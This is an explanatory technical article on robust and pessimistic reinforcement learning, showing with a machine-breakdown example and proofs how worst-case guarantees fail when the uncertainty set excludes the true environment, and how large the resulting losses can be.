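# Safety of pessimistic reinforcement learning when the uncertainty set excludes the true environment

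## What a pessimistic agent assumes about the world

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act so that it collects as much numerical reward as possible over time. It learns either by trying actions itself or by studying a record of actions that somebody else took, and it rarely knows exactly how its environment will respond. A pessimistic agent therefore considers a set of possible environments and chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst of them. If the real environment is in the set, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst case it planned for. Otherwise the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may do better than that worst case or far worse.

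Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to Satia and Lave's work in the 1970s on decision problems with "imprecisely known parameters". They date its modern form to 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended the standard planning algorithms to the worst case.

### Markov decision processes

Most of this work models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a patient's health as an example of a state and the choice of medication as an example of an action. The transition kernel lists the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend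 only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Policies are usually compared by their value, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full amount, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and a reward seven steps away for a little under half. Chen and colleagues call 1 divided by (1 minus the discount factor) the effective horizon, which here is 10 steps. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above the effective horizon, in this case 10.

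An agent that knows the kernel can compute the best policy by standard methods. An agent that has only an estimate could plan as if the estimate were correct, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a policy that performs well under the estimated kernel may not do so under a nearby one. Planning this way is also subject to the optimizer's curse, which Ou and Bi describe. An agent that picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one whose value was overestimated, so on average its choice does worse than estimated.

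### The max-min rule

The pessimistic agent replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set, a collection of kernels that it treats as possible. For each policy it finds the lowest value that the policy has under any kernel in the set. Then it picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in the set of V(π, P) ]

Here V(π, P) is the value of policy π when the kernel is P. The promised value is the minimum of V(π, P) over the kernels in the uncertainty set, for the policy the agent chooses. If the true kernel is in the set, the promised value is a lower bound on what the agent will obtain, because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value for any member. The assumption that the set contains the true kernel is the containment premise.

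Researchers often describe the rule as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, chooses the kernel from the uncertainty set that makes that policy perform worst. The adversary is only a way to picture the minimum. The method doesn't require the environment to be hostile, and it gives no special protection against one that is, because the true kernel may lie outside the set.

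### A machine that can break

A small example shows how much depends on this. An agent controls a machine that it can run slowly or fast. Slow running earns 0.5 a step for ever and never does any damage. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Fast running earns 1 a step, but after each step the machine breaks for good with probability p, and a broken machine earns nothing. Write V for the value of running fast. The agent earns 1 now, and with probability 1 − p it faces the same situation again one step later, so

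V = 1 + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Fast running beats slow running only if this exceeds 5, which happens when p is below 1/9, or about 0.11.

Suppose the agent's uncertainty set contains values of p from 0.02 to 0.08. The worst case for running the machine fast is p = 0.08, where fast running is worth 5.81. The other option is worth 5, so the agent runs the machine fast. If p is really 0.3, the machine lasts a little over three steps on average and fast running is worth 2.70, roughly half the value of the other option. The agent calculated correctly and was as cautious as its set allowed, but the set excluded the true value of p.

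If the uncertainty set had included values of p up to 0.3, the agent would have chosen slow running and collected 5. But a wider set can also make the agent too cautious. If p were really 0.02, fast running would be worth 8.47, and the agent with the wider set would give up 3.47 of that for safety it did not need. Designers therefore have a reason to keep sets small.

### Where the set comes from

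The most direct way to construct an uncertainty set, and the one that defines the robust MDP, is to take a ball around an estimate. The designer starts from a nominal kernel, the best single guess, and includes every kernel within a chosen distance of it. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the nominal guess for the machine is p = 0.05 and the radius is 0.03, the ball contains every value of p from 0.02 to 0.08.

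The radius can come from judgement or from data. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard formula for computing it from data, in which the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. For a model with two states and two actions, at 95% confidence, a log of 100 fast steps with five breakages gives a ball that reaches up to p = 0.22, and an agent with that set runs slowly. Shrinking the ball so that it reaches only p = 0.08 takes about 3,200 logged fast steps. Petrik and Russell consider such sets too conservative to be practical and use Bayesian methods to build tighter ones.

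The robust MDP framework assumes that the uncertainty set contains the true transition kernel. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the true kernel is unknown, then assumes that it lies in the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a bound on the distance between the true and estimated kernels, and on that basis describes the worst-case value as a lower bound on the true one. For sets built from random data, Grand-Clément states that the policy achieves its guaranteed return with a probability at least as large as the probability that the set contains the true kernel. A 95% set therefore supports 95% confidence in that return, provided the set really does have a 95% probability of containing the true kernel.

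The second construction is used in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the danger with a one-step problem in which the average reward is zero for every action, with random noise of about 1 either way. If an action appears a hundred times in the dataset, its estimated average will be within about 0.1 of zero. If it appears only once, its estimate can easily be 1. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose the one with the least data, because its estimate is the noisiest. The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties where there is less data. In the version that Chi and colleagues present, the penalty for a state-action pair that never appears in the data is large enough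 to reduce the estimate to zero, the lowest possible value.

This procedure is closely related to taking the worst case over an uncertainty set, although it doesn't use such a set. In the machine example, taking the worst case over the ball of radius 0.03 gives 5.81, the same as planning with the nominal p = 0.05 and subtracting a penalty of about 0.16 for each fast step. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) makes the link explicit and treats offline learning as a max-min problem over a set of plausible kernels.

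Instead of assuming that the true kernel is in the set, a penalty-based agent assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the error it is meant to cover. Jin and colleagues require this to hold at every state, action and step at once, with high probability over the draw of the dataset. When it holds, the agent's estimate does not exceed the real value of its policy. They also require the dataset to be "compliant", meaning that the recorded rewards and next states came from the same MDP in which the agent will act. They call this assumption minimal, and it is minimal compared with what earlier theory required, but it still excludes a log taken from a different machine.

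*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a third way to choose the set, using a Bayesian agent. The agent starts with a list of world-models and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the world. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight, and applies the max-min rule to them. Suppose the agent with the machine considers three hypotheses: p = 0.02 with weight 0.50, p = 0.08 with weight 0.46, and p = 0.3 with weight 0.04. If β = 0.95, it keeps only the first two and runs the machine fast, but if β = 0.97, it has to keep all three and runs the machine slowly.

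For the uncertainty set to contain the true environment at a given moment, that environment must be on the agent's list of models and have enough weight at that moment to be selected. Cohen and Hutter assume the first condition, and argue that this is harmless if the list is long enough, for instance if it holds every model that a computer program could approximate. But nobody can compute with such a list, so any real agent will have a shorter one.

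### Three different failures

"The guarantee failed" can mean several things, which do not always happen together. The table shows the results of running the machine fast for various true values of p, with the agent's uncertainty set still 0.02 to 0.08.

| True p | Value of running fast | Promise of 5.81 kept? | Better than slow running (5)? | Chance of a breakdown within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
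| 0.02 | 8.47 | yes | yes | 18% |
| 0.08 | 5.81 | yes, exactly | yes | 57% |
| 0.10 | 5.26 | no | yes | 65% |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | no | no | 97% |

The mildest failure is that the promised value is too high. At p = 0.10 the agent gets 5.26 instead of the promised 5.81, but it still makes the right choice. Whether the shortfall matters depends on who relied on the promised value. Petrik and Russell call an estimate safe if, with high probability, it does not exceed the true return. They want such estimates because people use them to decide whether to deploy a policy. Those people can respond to a low estimate by gathering more data or keeping the policy they already have, but they get no such warning if the estimate is wrongly high.

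It is worse if the chosen policy earns less than a safe alternative would have, as at p = 0.3. When the alternative's value is known exactly, as it is for slow running, this can only happen if the promise was also broken. When that value is uncertain, the agent can receive what it was promised and still have chosen poorly. Suppose slow running might earn anything from 0.5 to 0.7 a step and really earns 0.7, for a total of 7. The pessimistic agent values it at 5, so it runs fast. At a true p of 0.08 it receives the promised 5.81, which is less than the 7 it would have earned by running slowly. This happens even though the uncertainty set contains the true environment, because containment guarantees a minimum value for the agent's chosen policy, not that this policy is better than the ones it rejected.

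A high value does not rule out catastrophe, as the last column of the table shows. Value is an average over possible futures, with distant ones discounted, so it can be high even when ruin is nearly certain. Even at p = 0.02, where the agent does far better than its worst-case estimate, the machine is sure to break eventually if the agent keeps running it fast. That may be acceptable if a breakdown means only lost output, but if it injures an operator, the max-min rule takes the injury into account only if the reward does. A penalty of 2 for a breakdown lowers the worst-case value of fast running to 4.88, which is enough to make the agent run the machine slowly.

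This works only for harms that the designers thought of. Cohen and Hutter want to prevent failures that nobody knows how to specify in advance, so they prove separately that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. That result also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list.

### How the truth gets left out

An engineer who ends up with a set that stops at 0.08, when p is really 0.3, could have got there by any of these routes:

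- The data were few or unlucky. Even a correctly built 95% set can miss the truth one time in twenty.
- The set has the wrong shape. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) notes that sets based on two common measures, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, contain no kernel that allows a next state the nominal kernel rules out. If the nominal kernel says that the machine never breaks, no radius will bring breakage in. Total variation and Wasserstein sets do leave room for it.
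- The model has no state for what happens. The machine catches fire, and the list of states has only "working" and "broken".
- The log is wrong, because of faulty sensors, because it describes another machine, or because somebody tampered with it.
- The learner searches a class of functions or models too simple to include the true one.
- A Bayesian agent gave the true hypothesis no prior weight, or so little that it missed the cut.
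- The chance of breaking depends on something that the state omits, such as wear, so that no single p is correct.
- The machine, or the people around it, changed after the agent went to work.

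## How the worst-case guarantee is proved, and the weaker condition that suffices

The short proof of the guarantee is that the minimum value over a set cannot exceed the value for any member. This assumes the minimum is already known, but an agent cannot try every kernel in an infinite set. It computes the worst case by looking one step ahead at a time. A proof that follows this computation shows where the uncertainty set needs to contain the true kernel and what weaker condition would suffice.

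### The robust Bellman operator

An agent that knows the kernel can compute values from a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The robust Bellman operator replaces that average with the worst one the uncertainty set allows. It takes a list W of numbers, one for each state, and turns it into a new list TW:

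(TW)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of p·W ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and U(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities p that the agent considers possible after action a in state s. The product p·W is the expected next value under p. Taking a separate minimum for each state and action assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each pair independently.

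Grand-Clément proves that the operator is monotone, which means that raising entries of W never lowers an entry of TW. The operator is also a contraction, which means that if two lists differ by at most d in every state, the lists it produces from them differ by at most γd. An agent can therefore start from any list and apply the operator repeatedly, and the lists will converge to the fixed point, the only list that the operator leaves unchanged.

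In the machine example, where the set runs from p = 0.02 to p = 0.08, a broken machine is worth 0, so only the value of a working machine has to be computed. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.83 and 2.51. The value reaches 4.93 after ten rounds and converges to 5.81, the promised value. In every round, p = 0.08 gives the minimum and running fast gives the maximum.

### The proof, line by line

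Let W be the fixed point and π the policy that takes the maximizing action in each state. Let V be the real value of π. For each state s, let r(s), U(s) and p* be the reward, uncertainty set and true next-state probabilities for the action π takes in s.

1. W(s) = r(s) + γ × min over p in U(s) of p·W, because W is the fixed point.
2. The minimum in line 1 is at most p*·W, because p* is in U(s). Containment enters here and nowhere else.
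3. Therefore W(s) ≤ r(s) + γ p*·W.
4. V(s) = r(s) + γ p*·V, which is Bellman's relation for the real environment.
5. Subtracting line 4 from line 3 gives W(s) − V(s) ≤ γ p*·(W − V).
6. Let D be the largest value of W − V in any state. An average of W − V cannot exceed D, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is less than 1, D cannot be positive, and W(s) ≤ V(s) in every state.

A set built from random data may exclude the true environment with some small probability δ, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) prove this without assuming rectangularity in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. When a designer builds a separate set for each state-action pair, every set has to contain the true model for its pair. Petrik and Russell divide δ equally among the pairs, because the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the individual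 probabilities. With two states and two actions, an overall δ of 5% leaves 1.25% for each pair.

### A weaker condition

Line 2 uses containment only to reach an inequality, and the rest of the proof uses only the inequality. Petrik and Russell turn this observation into a lemma. The promised value is a lower bound on the real one whenever, in every state and for the action the policy takes there,

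min over p in U(s) of p·W ≤ p*·W.

The lowest expected next value across the set must be no higher than the true expected next value. Containment guarantees this for every list W, but the proof needs it only for the list the agent computed.

Suppose the machine breaks with probability 0.01. The set starts at 0.02, so it excludes the true kernel. The worst expected next value in the set is 0.92 × 5.81 = 5.35, and the true one is 0.99 × 5.81 = 5.76. The condition holds, and so does the guarantee of 5.81, because the true value of running fast is 9.17. At p = 0.10, the true expected next value is 5.23, the condition fails, and the agent gets less than the guaranteed 5.81. The shortfall depends on how far the true kernel lies from the set.

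The condition concerns an average, so errors can cancel. Suppose each fast step has a 0.10 chance of breaking the machine and a 0.05 chance of leading to an upgraded machine, which earns 1 per step forever and is worth 10. The agent's model includes the upgraded state, but its uncertainty set gives that state zero probability. The set is now wrong about both outcomes. The true expected next value is 0.85 × 5.81 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.44, still above 5.35, and the true value of running fast is 6.17.

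The condition covers only the actions the policy takes, so the set may also be badly wrong about other actions. Even Petrik and Russell's condition is stronger than necessary, because an overestimate in one state can be offset by an underestimate in another that the policy visits more often.

In a related result, Behzadian and colleagues bound the loss from caution using the span of a set, which is the difference between the highest and lowest expected next value that its members give. The promised value falls short of the best guarantee available at the same confidence by at most the largest span divided by (1 − γ). The set's volume does not appear in this bound. A set can leave the split of probability between two equally valuable next states completely open without increasing its span.

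### Sets that do not need to contain the truth

A designer who needs only the weaker condition does not need a confidence region, which is a set built to contain the true kernel with a stated probability. Suppose that, given the data, the probability that p is at most 0.08 is 95%. Then the agent can use a set with a single member, p = 0.08. Its promise is again 5.81 and holds with 95% probability, even though the true p is almost certainly not exactly 0.08. A 95% confidence region centred on the best estimate would have to extend beyond 0.08, because part of the 5% it excludes lies at values of p too low to do harm.

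With only two next states, the harmful direction is obvious. In larger problems it depends on W, which depends on the set that the agent has yet to build. Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), handles this circular dependence by trial and error. It starts with a guess at W and a posterior, the probability distribution over kernels obtained by combining a prior with the data.

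For each state and action, RSVF draws 1,000 samples from the posterior and sorts them by the expected next value they give under a value function W. It then finds the threshold that the true expected next value exceeds with the required probability. A set is safe for W exactly when at least one of its members gives an expected next value at or below that threshold. RSVF builds the smallest ball that is safe for W, solves the max-min problem, and checks whether the ball is also safe for the new W that results. If not, it adds the new W to its list and builds a ball that is safe for every W on the list. The loop may never end, so Petrik and Russell switch to credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence regions, after 100 rounds.

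RSVF was tested on a single state with one action and five possible next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each method computed lower bounds with 95% confidence from 200 simulated datasets of each size. The bounds from confidence and credible regions were never too high, while RSVF's were too high about 5% of the time, as expected of a 95% bound. A bound that never fails at this confidence level is lower than necessary, and RSVF's bounds were closer to the true value. Planning with the average kernel came closer still, but gave no meaningful protection.

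In this test, Petrik and Russell made the confidence regions less cautious by treating any next state missing from the data as impossible. Such a region excludes the true environment whenever a possible next state does not appear in the data, yet none of the resulting bounds failed.

No robust method, including RSVF, violated its guarantee on either of two complete MDPs, the standard test problem RiverSwim and a model of a growing animal population. In an earlier paper on the method, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) found the same on a model of an invasive species, where RSVF's bounds were tighter than those from credible regions by a factor of almost two. They attribute the remaining conservatism to dividing δ among states and actions, approximations in building each set, and rectangularity.

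In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) replace the minimum in the robust Bellman operator with a low percentile of the expected next value under the posterior, so they don't need an explicit uncertainty set. Their example is a single step with three possible outcomes. Two give a reward of 0.25, and the third, which has a mean probability of about 0.04, gives −1. At 80% confidence, a credible region gives a lower bound of 0.025. Lobo and colleagues report the true 80% bound as 0.17. An exact calculation for their distribution gives 0.15, which is six times the bound from the credible region.

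### What the weaker condition still assumes

In the single-state test, Petrik and Russell drew the true kernel from the same prior they gave the Bayesian methods, then simulated the data from that kernel. The 5% failure rate therefore confirms only that RSVF works as intended when its assumptions are true.

One of these assumptions is that each recorded next state is an independent draw from the true kernel. If a faulty logger writes every step ten times, 100 real steps look like 1,000, and the posterior becomes much too narrow.

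The prior matters at least as much. Suppose an engineer has seen 50 breakages in 1,000 fast steps on similar machines and uses this record as the prior for a new machine whose true breakage probability p is 0.3. Twenty steps on the new machine produce six breakages. The posterior is then based on 56 breakages in 1,020 steps and puts 95% probability on p being below about 0.067. The agent therefore promises 6.2 for running fast, with 95% confidence, but will get only 2.70.

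A frequentist guarantee would not depend on the prior. It requires the method to succeed on 95% of the datasets that the true kernel could produce, whatever that kernel is. Petrik and Russell warn that RSVF cannot offer this, because their proof treats W as a constant. That is valid once the data are fixed, but W varies across datasets. A confidence region can give the frequentist guarantee because it is more cautious and protects every W at once.

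Neither kind of guarantee holds if the model omits a state. If the machine can catch fire and the model lists only "working" and "broken", line 4 of the proof is false because the real value depends on a state for which W has no entry. Comparing averages over the listed states cannot fix this. The proof also assumes the rewards are known.

### What the confidence level leaves out

The error rate δ covers bad luck in the data. It does not cover the chance that the independence assumption, the prior or the list of states is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk: a calculated probability is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. Write F for a broken promise and A for the case in which all the assumptions are true. Then

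P(F) = P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A) ≤ δ + P(not A).

The inequality holds because P(F | A) is at most δ and the other probabilities are at most 1.

Suppose an agent has δ = 5%, and an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that some assumption is false and a 50% chance that the promise fails if so. The promise then fails with probability at most 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 9.5%, nearly twice δ. If the engineer knew nothing about what happens when an assumption is false, the inequality would still cap the risk at 15%.

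If the designer cuts δ to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 5.1%, almost all of it from the assumptions. A smaller δ widens the set, which may then cover some of the cases in which an assumption is false, but the effect is modest. For a log of 100 fast steps with five breakages, the standard confidence region would extend to p = 0.27 instead of 0.22. If the log came from a different machine and the real p is 0.3, neither region contains it.

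The smaller δ is, the more the second term dominates. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

They also discuss a real safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that it was wrong somewhere. Ord and colleagues do not claim to know such error rates precisely. Their evidence comes from other fields, such as a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11%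 of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. This is weak evidence about any particular learning system, but it makes a figure like one in a billion hard to take at face value.

A false assumption can also make the agent safer than it believes, as when the machine breaks with probability 0.01 instead of 0.02. This is plausible at δ = 5%, because a mistaken model might well fail less than 5% of the time. Ord and colleagues argue that it becomes less likely as the stated risk approaches zero, since almost any other figure would then be higher.

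A second safety argument can reduce P(not A) if it does not share the weaknesses of the first, but more data of the same kind will not. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Two arguments that rely on the same log are not independent, because both fail if the log came from the wrong machine.

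## How losses grow as the true environment moves away from the set

The proof of the guarantee requires the lowest expected next value over the uncertainty set to be no higher than the expected next value in the true environment. When it is higher, carrying the excess through the same steps gives the exact shortfall.

### The shortfall, state by state

Let W be the list of promised values and V the real values of the agent's policy. In each state s, U(s) and p* are again the uncertainty set and the true next-state probabilities for the action the policy takes. The gap g(s) measures how far the set is too optimistic there:

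g(s) = [ min over p in U(s) of p·W ] − p*·W

Subtracting Bellman's relation for V from the one for W gives

W(s) − V(s) = γ g(s) + γ p*·(W − V).

The shortfall in a state is therefore this step's discounted gap plus the discounted average shortfall in the states that really follow. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives, for a starting state s₀,

W(s₀) − V(s₀) = γ × [ sum over states s of N(s) g(s) ].

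N(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the true environment, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. A state where the set is too pessimistic has a negative gap, which offsets positive gaps elsewhere. The identity assumes the agent computed W exactly. A learned approximation of W adds further error.

In the machine example, the largest failure probability in the set is p = 0.08, but the true p is 0.3. The worst-case value over the set is 5.81 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one, so the true p lowers the expected value of the next state by (0.92 − 0.70) × 5.81 = 1.28. The machine survives each step with probability 0.7, so the discounted number of visits to the working state is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 2.70. The total shortfall is 0.9 × 2.70 × 1.28 = 3.11, which is the difference between the worst-case value of 5.81 and the true value of 2.70.

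### Bounding the shortfall by distance

The gap depends on the true kernel, which nobody knows, but a bound on the distance from that kernel to the set also bounds the gap. The set's lowest expected next value is no higher than the one given by any particular member q, so g(s) is at most (q − p*)·W. That in turn is at most the total variation distance between q and p*, multiplied by the range of W, meaning its highest entry minus its lowest. The best choice of q is the member nearest to p*. If D is the largest such distance in any state, then

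shortfall ≤ γ × D × (range of W) / (1 − γ),

because the discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ).

For the machine, D is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, and the bound is 0.9 × 0.22 × 5.81 × 10 = 11.5. This bound is useless because rewards are never negative, so the shortfall cannot exceed the promised 5.81.

The shortfall depends on the true kernel's distance from the set, not from the nominal model. A true p of 0.07 is 0.02 away from the nominal 0.05, but it lies inside the set and causes no shortfall. With a total variation ball, the distance to the set, D, is the distance to the nominal kernel minus the radius, here 0.25 − 0.03. Each 0.01 added to the radius reduces D by 0.01 until the true kernel is inside. Enlarging a Kullback–Leibler ball does not reduce D if the nominal kernel rules out breakage, because a true p of 0.3 stays 0.3 away at any radius.

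At least with a total variation ball, a designer who had a reliable limit on D could widen the ball by that amount and would not need the bound. The bound is more useful for estimating how much could be lost if the set were wrong by a given amount.

### Counting visits

The coarse bound is loose for the machine because it uses ten discounted visits to the state where the model is wrong, when the actual number is 2.70. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, prove a bound that weights the model error in each state by the discounted visits to it in the true environment. They measure the error relative to a simulator, which serves as the nominal model. The same weighting works for distances to the set and gives a bound of 0.9 × 5.81 × 2.70 × 0.22 = 3.11 for the machine. This bound is exact because, with only two possible next states, the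 gap equals the distance times the range of W.

Weighting the error by visits tightens the bound most when the model is wrong only in states the policy rarely visits. If the error of 0.22 were confined to a state with a discounted visit count of 0.1, and W had the same range, the weighted bound would be 0.12, while the coarse bound would still be 11.5.

The agent doesn't know how often it will visit each state in the true environment, but it can count visits under the worst kernel in its set. A second form of the identity uses that count, with the gap computed from the real values V instead of W. For the machine, this gives 0.9 × 5.81 × (0.22 × 2.70), which is again 3.11. Replacing the unknown range of V with its maximum of 10 gives 11.5 again.

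To protect the user, Chow and colleagues' algorithm also keeps an existing policy unless the new policy's promised value is higher than the existing policy's known performance. This rule is sensible, but it too relies on the uncertainty set containing the true environment, and it would allow fast running at p = 0.3.

### Irreversible states and long horizons

Suppose a broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. With the same set, the agent's worst-case estimate for running fast would be 9.33, and at p = 0.3 it would get 7.87. The shortfall is 1.45 instead of 3.11, although the distance from the set is still 0.22. The repairable machine spends more time in the state where the model is wrong, with 7.87 discounted visits instead of 2.70. But a breakdown now only delays earnings by one step, so the gap per visit is 0.21 instead of 1.28.

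An irreversible loss costs more as the horizon grows. Take a set that allows p up to 0.001 and a true p of 0.011, so that the distance is only 0.01:

| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent breakage: promised value | 9.91 | 91.0 |
| Permanent breakage: real value | 9.10 | 47.9 |
| Share of the promise lost | 8% | 47% |
| Repairable breakage: share lost | 1% | 1% |

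With the longer horizon, slow running is worth 50, so an error of one percentage point is enough to make the agent choose the wrong action.

How much of this is unavoidable? The standard result on the subject, known as the simulation lemma, compares the value of one policy under two kernels. With rewards between 0 and 1 it bounds the difference by γD/(1 − γ)², which is 19.8 for the machine. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace its looseness to the way the usual proof adds up errors. The proof allows a fresh fraction D of the probability to go astray at every step, and after enough steps this exceeds the whole. They track the probability that the two models still share instead, which after t steps is at least (1 − D)ᵗ, and obtain

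difference ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − D)).

This also bounds the shortfall, because the promised value is at most the policy's value under the member of the set nearest to the true environment. For D = 0.22, the bound is 6.64, which is a third of the old figure but still more than the promised value of 5.81.

No formula that uses only D and γ can give a tighter bound. Lobel and Parr show this with a pair of models that are essentially the machine example. In one, a state earns 1 per step forever, and in the other, the system leaves that state with probability D at each step and then earns nothing. Moving p from 0 to 0.22 lowers the return by exactly 6.64, while moving it from 0.08 to 0.30 lowers it by 3.11. The distance is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of the particular problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator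 Learning* (2026) treats the result as a reason to improve how models are trained instead of looking for tighter bounds.

### Two linear bounds that answer other questions

Some published bounds look like bounds on the shortfall but measure something else. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, study Wasserstein balls. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For a ball of radius ε they prove

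0 ≤ V_true − V_robust ≤ 2 L_r ε (1 + γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_P)],

after their double sum is written in closed form. V_true is the best value any policy could achieve in the true environment and V_robust is the promised value. L_r and L_P limit how sharply the reward and the true kernel can change between neighbouring states and actions, and L_P must be below 1/γ. The bound grows linearly with the radius and does not depend on the number of dimensions.

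Neufeld and Sester explicitly assume that the ball contains the true kernel, so their result bounds the value lost to caution only in that case. When the true kernel is outside the ball, even the left-hand inequality can fail. At p = 0.3, for example, the best achievable value for the machine is 5, from running slowly, which is below the agent's guaranteed value of 5.81.

In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) studies a setting where the true kernel may lie outside the set. An engineer samples random disturbances from one system and deploys the robust policy on another. Ramani bounds the policy's loss, relative to the best policy for the second system, by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the set's radius and can shrink to zero as data accumulate. The second is proportional to the distance between the two systems' disturbance distributions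 and does not depend on the amount of data or the radius.

This bound formalizes the earlier point about a log from the wrong machine, but it understates the benefit of caution. Ramani measures the mismatch from the sampled distribution, so the bound does not shrink when the set is wide enough to cover the mismatch. Suppose an engineer has unlimited data from a machine with p = 0.05 and widens the set to reach 0.3. On a new machine with p = 0.3, the agent runs the machine slowly, which is the best policy, and loses nothing. The bound still grows, because the mismatch term is unchanged and the wider radius increases the other term.

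### Planning for a truth outside the set

The max-min rule ranks policies only by their worst case inside the uncertainty set, so it rates two policies with the same worst case equally even if one performs very badly just outside the set. In 2006, Aharon Ben-Tal, Stephen Boyd and Arkadi Nemirovski proposed a remedy for optimization problems in general, the comprehensive robust counterpart, which later work calls the globalized robust counterpart. It requires a constraint to hold in full for every parameter value in a normal range. For values outside the range, it allows violations of at most a constant α times the distance to the range.

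For the machine's value, a promise of v would mean that the agent gets at least v when p is in the set, and at least v − α(p − 0.08) when p is higher. Suppose the agent can either always run fast or always run slowly. With α = 10, the highest promise fast running can support is 4.76, because its value falls too steeply just beyond 0.08. Slow running supports a promise of 5, so the agent runs slowly and is safe at p = 0.3. With α = 20, fast running supports 5.61, so the agent chooses it. The designer no longer depends entirely on where the set ends, but must decide how steep a decline is acceptable.

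Robust satisficing removes the set altogether. ("Satisficing" means aiming for a result that is good enough.) Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, analyse the version for a single decision. The user names a target cost τ, and the method finds the decision with the smallest k such that, for every distribution P,

expected cost under P − τ ≤ k × distance from P to the data's distribution.

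This limits the cost itself at any distance. Li and colleagues prove that k never needs to be larger than the maximum rate at which the cost can change with the random outcome.

The protection depends on the target. If we replace the cost with the machine's return and measure distance from the nominal p = 0.05, slow running meets a target of 5 with k = 0. Slow running cannot reach a target of 6, and always running fast requires k = 17.5 for that target. At p = 0.3, this guarantees a return of only 6 − 17.5 × 0.25 ≈ 1.6. The guarantee holds, since the agent gets 2.70, but it is too low to be reassuring.

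### Robust satisficing in sequential problems

*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to MDPs but limits something other than the return. It starts from a linear program for solving MDPs in which the unknowns are visit counts. The count u(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and u(s) is the total for the state. This total cannot exceed the probability d(s) of starting in s plus the discounted flow into s.

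With equal weights on the states, the program is:

- Minimize the sum of k(s) over all states.
- For every state s and every kernel P, require u(s) − [ d(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) ] ≤ k(s) × distance(P, P̂), where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′.
- Require Σ r(s, a) u(s, a) ≥ τ, where the sum runs over all states and actions.

P̂ is the estimated kernel. When P equals P̂, the distance between them is zero, so the visit counts are feasible and the policy reaches the target τ. For other kernels, the visit counts may exceed what is possible under P, and the permitted excess grows with the distance from P̂. Ruan and colleagues contrast this with the robust version of the program, which allows no excess for kernels in the uncertainty set and does not limit it for kernels outside.

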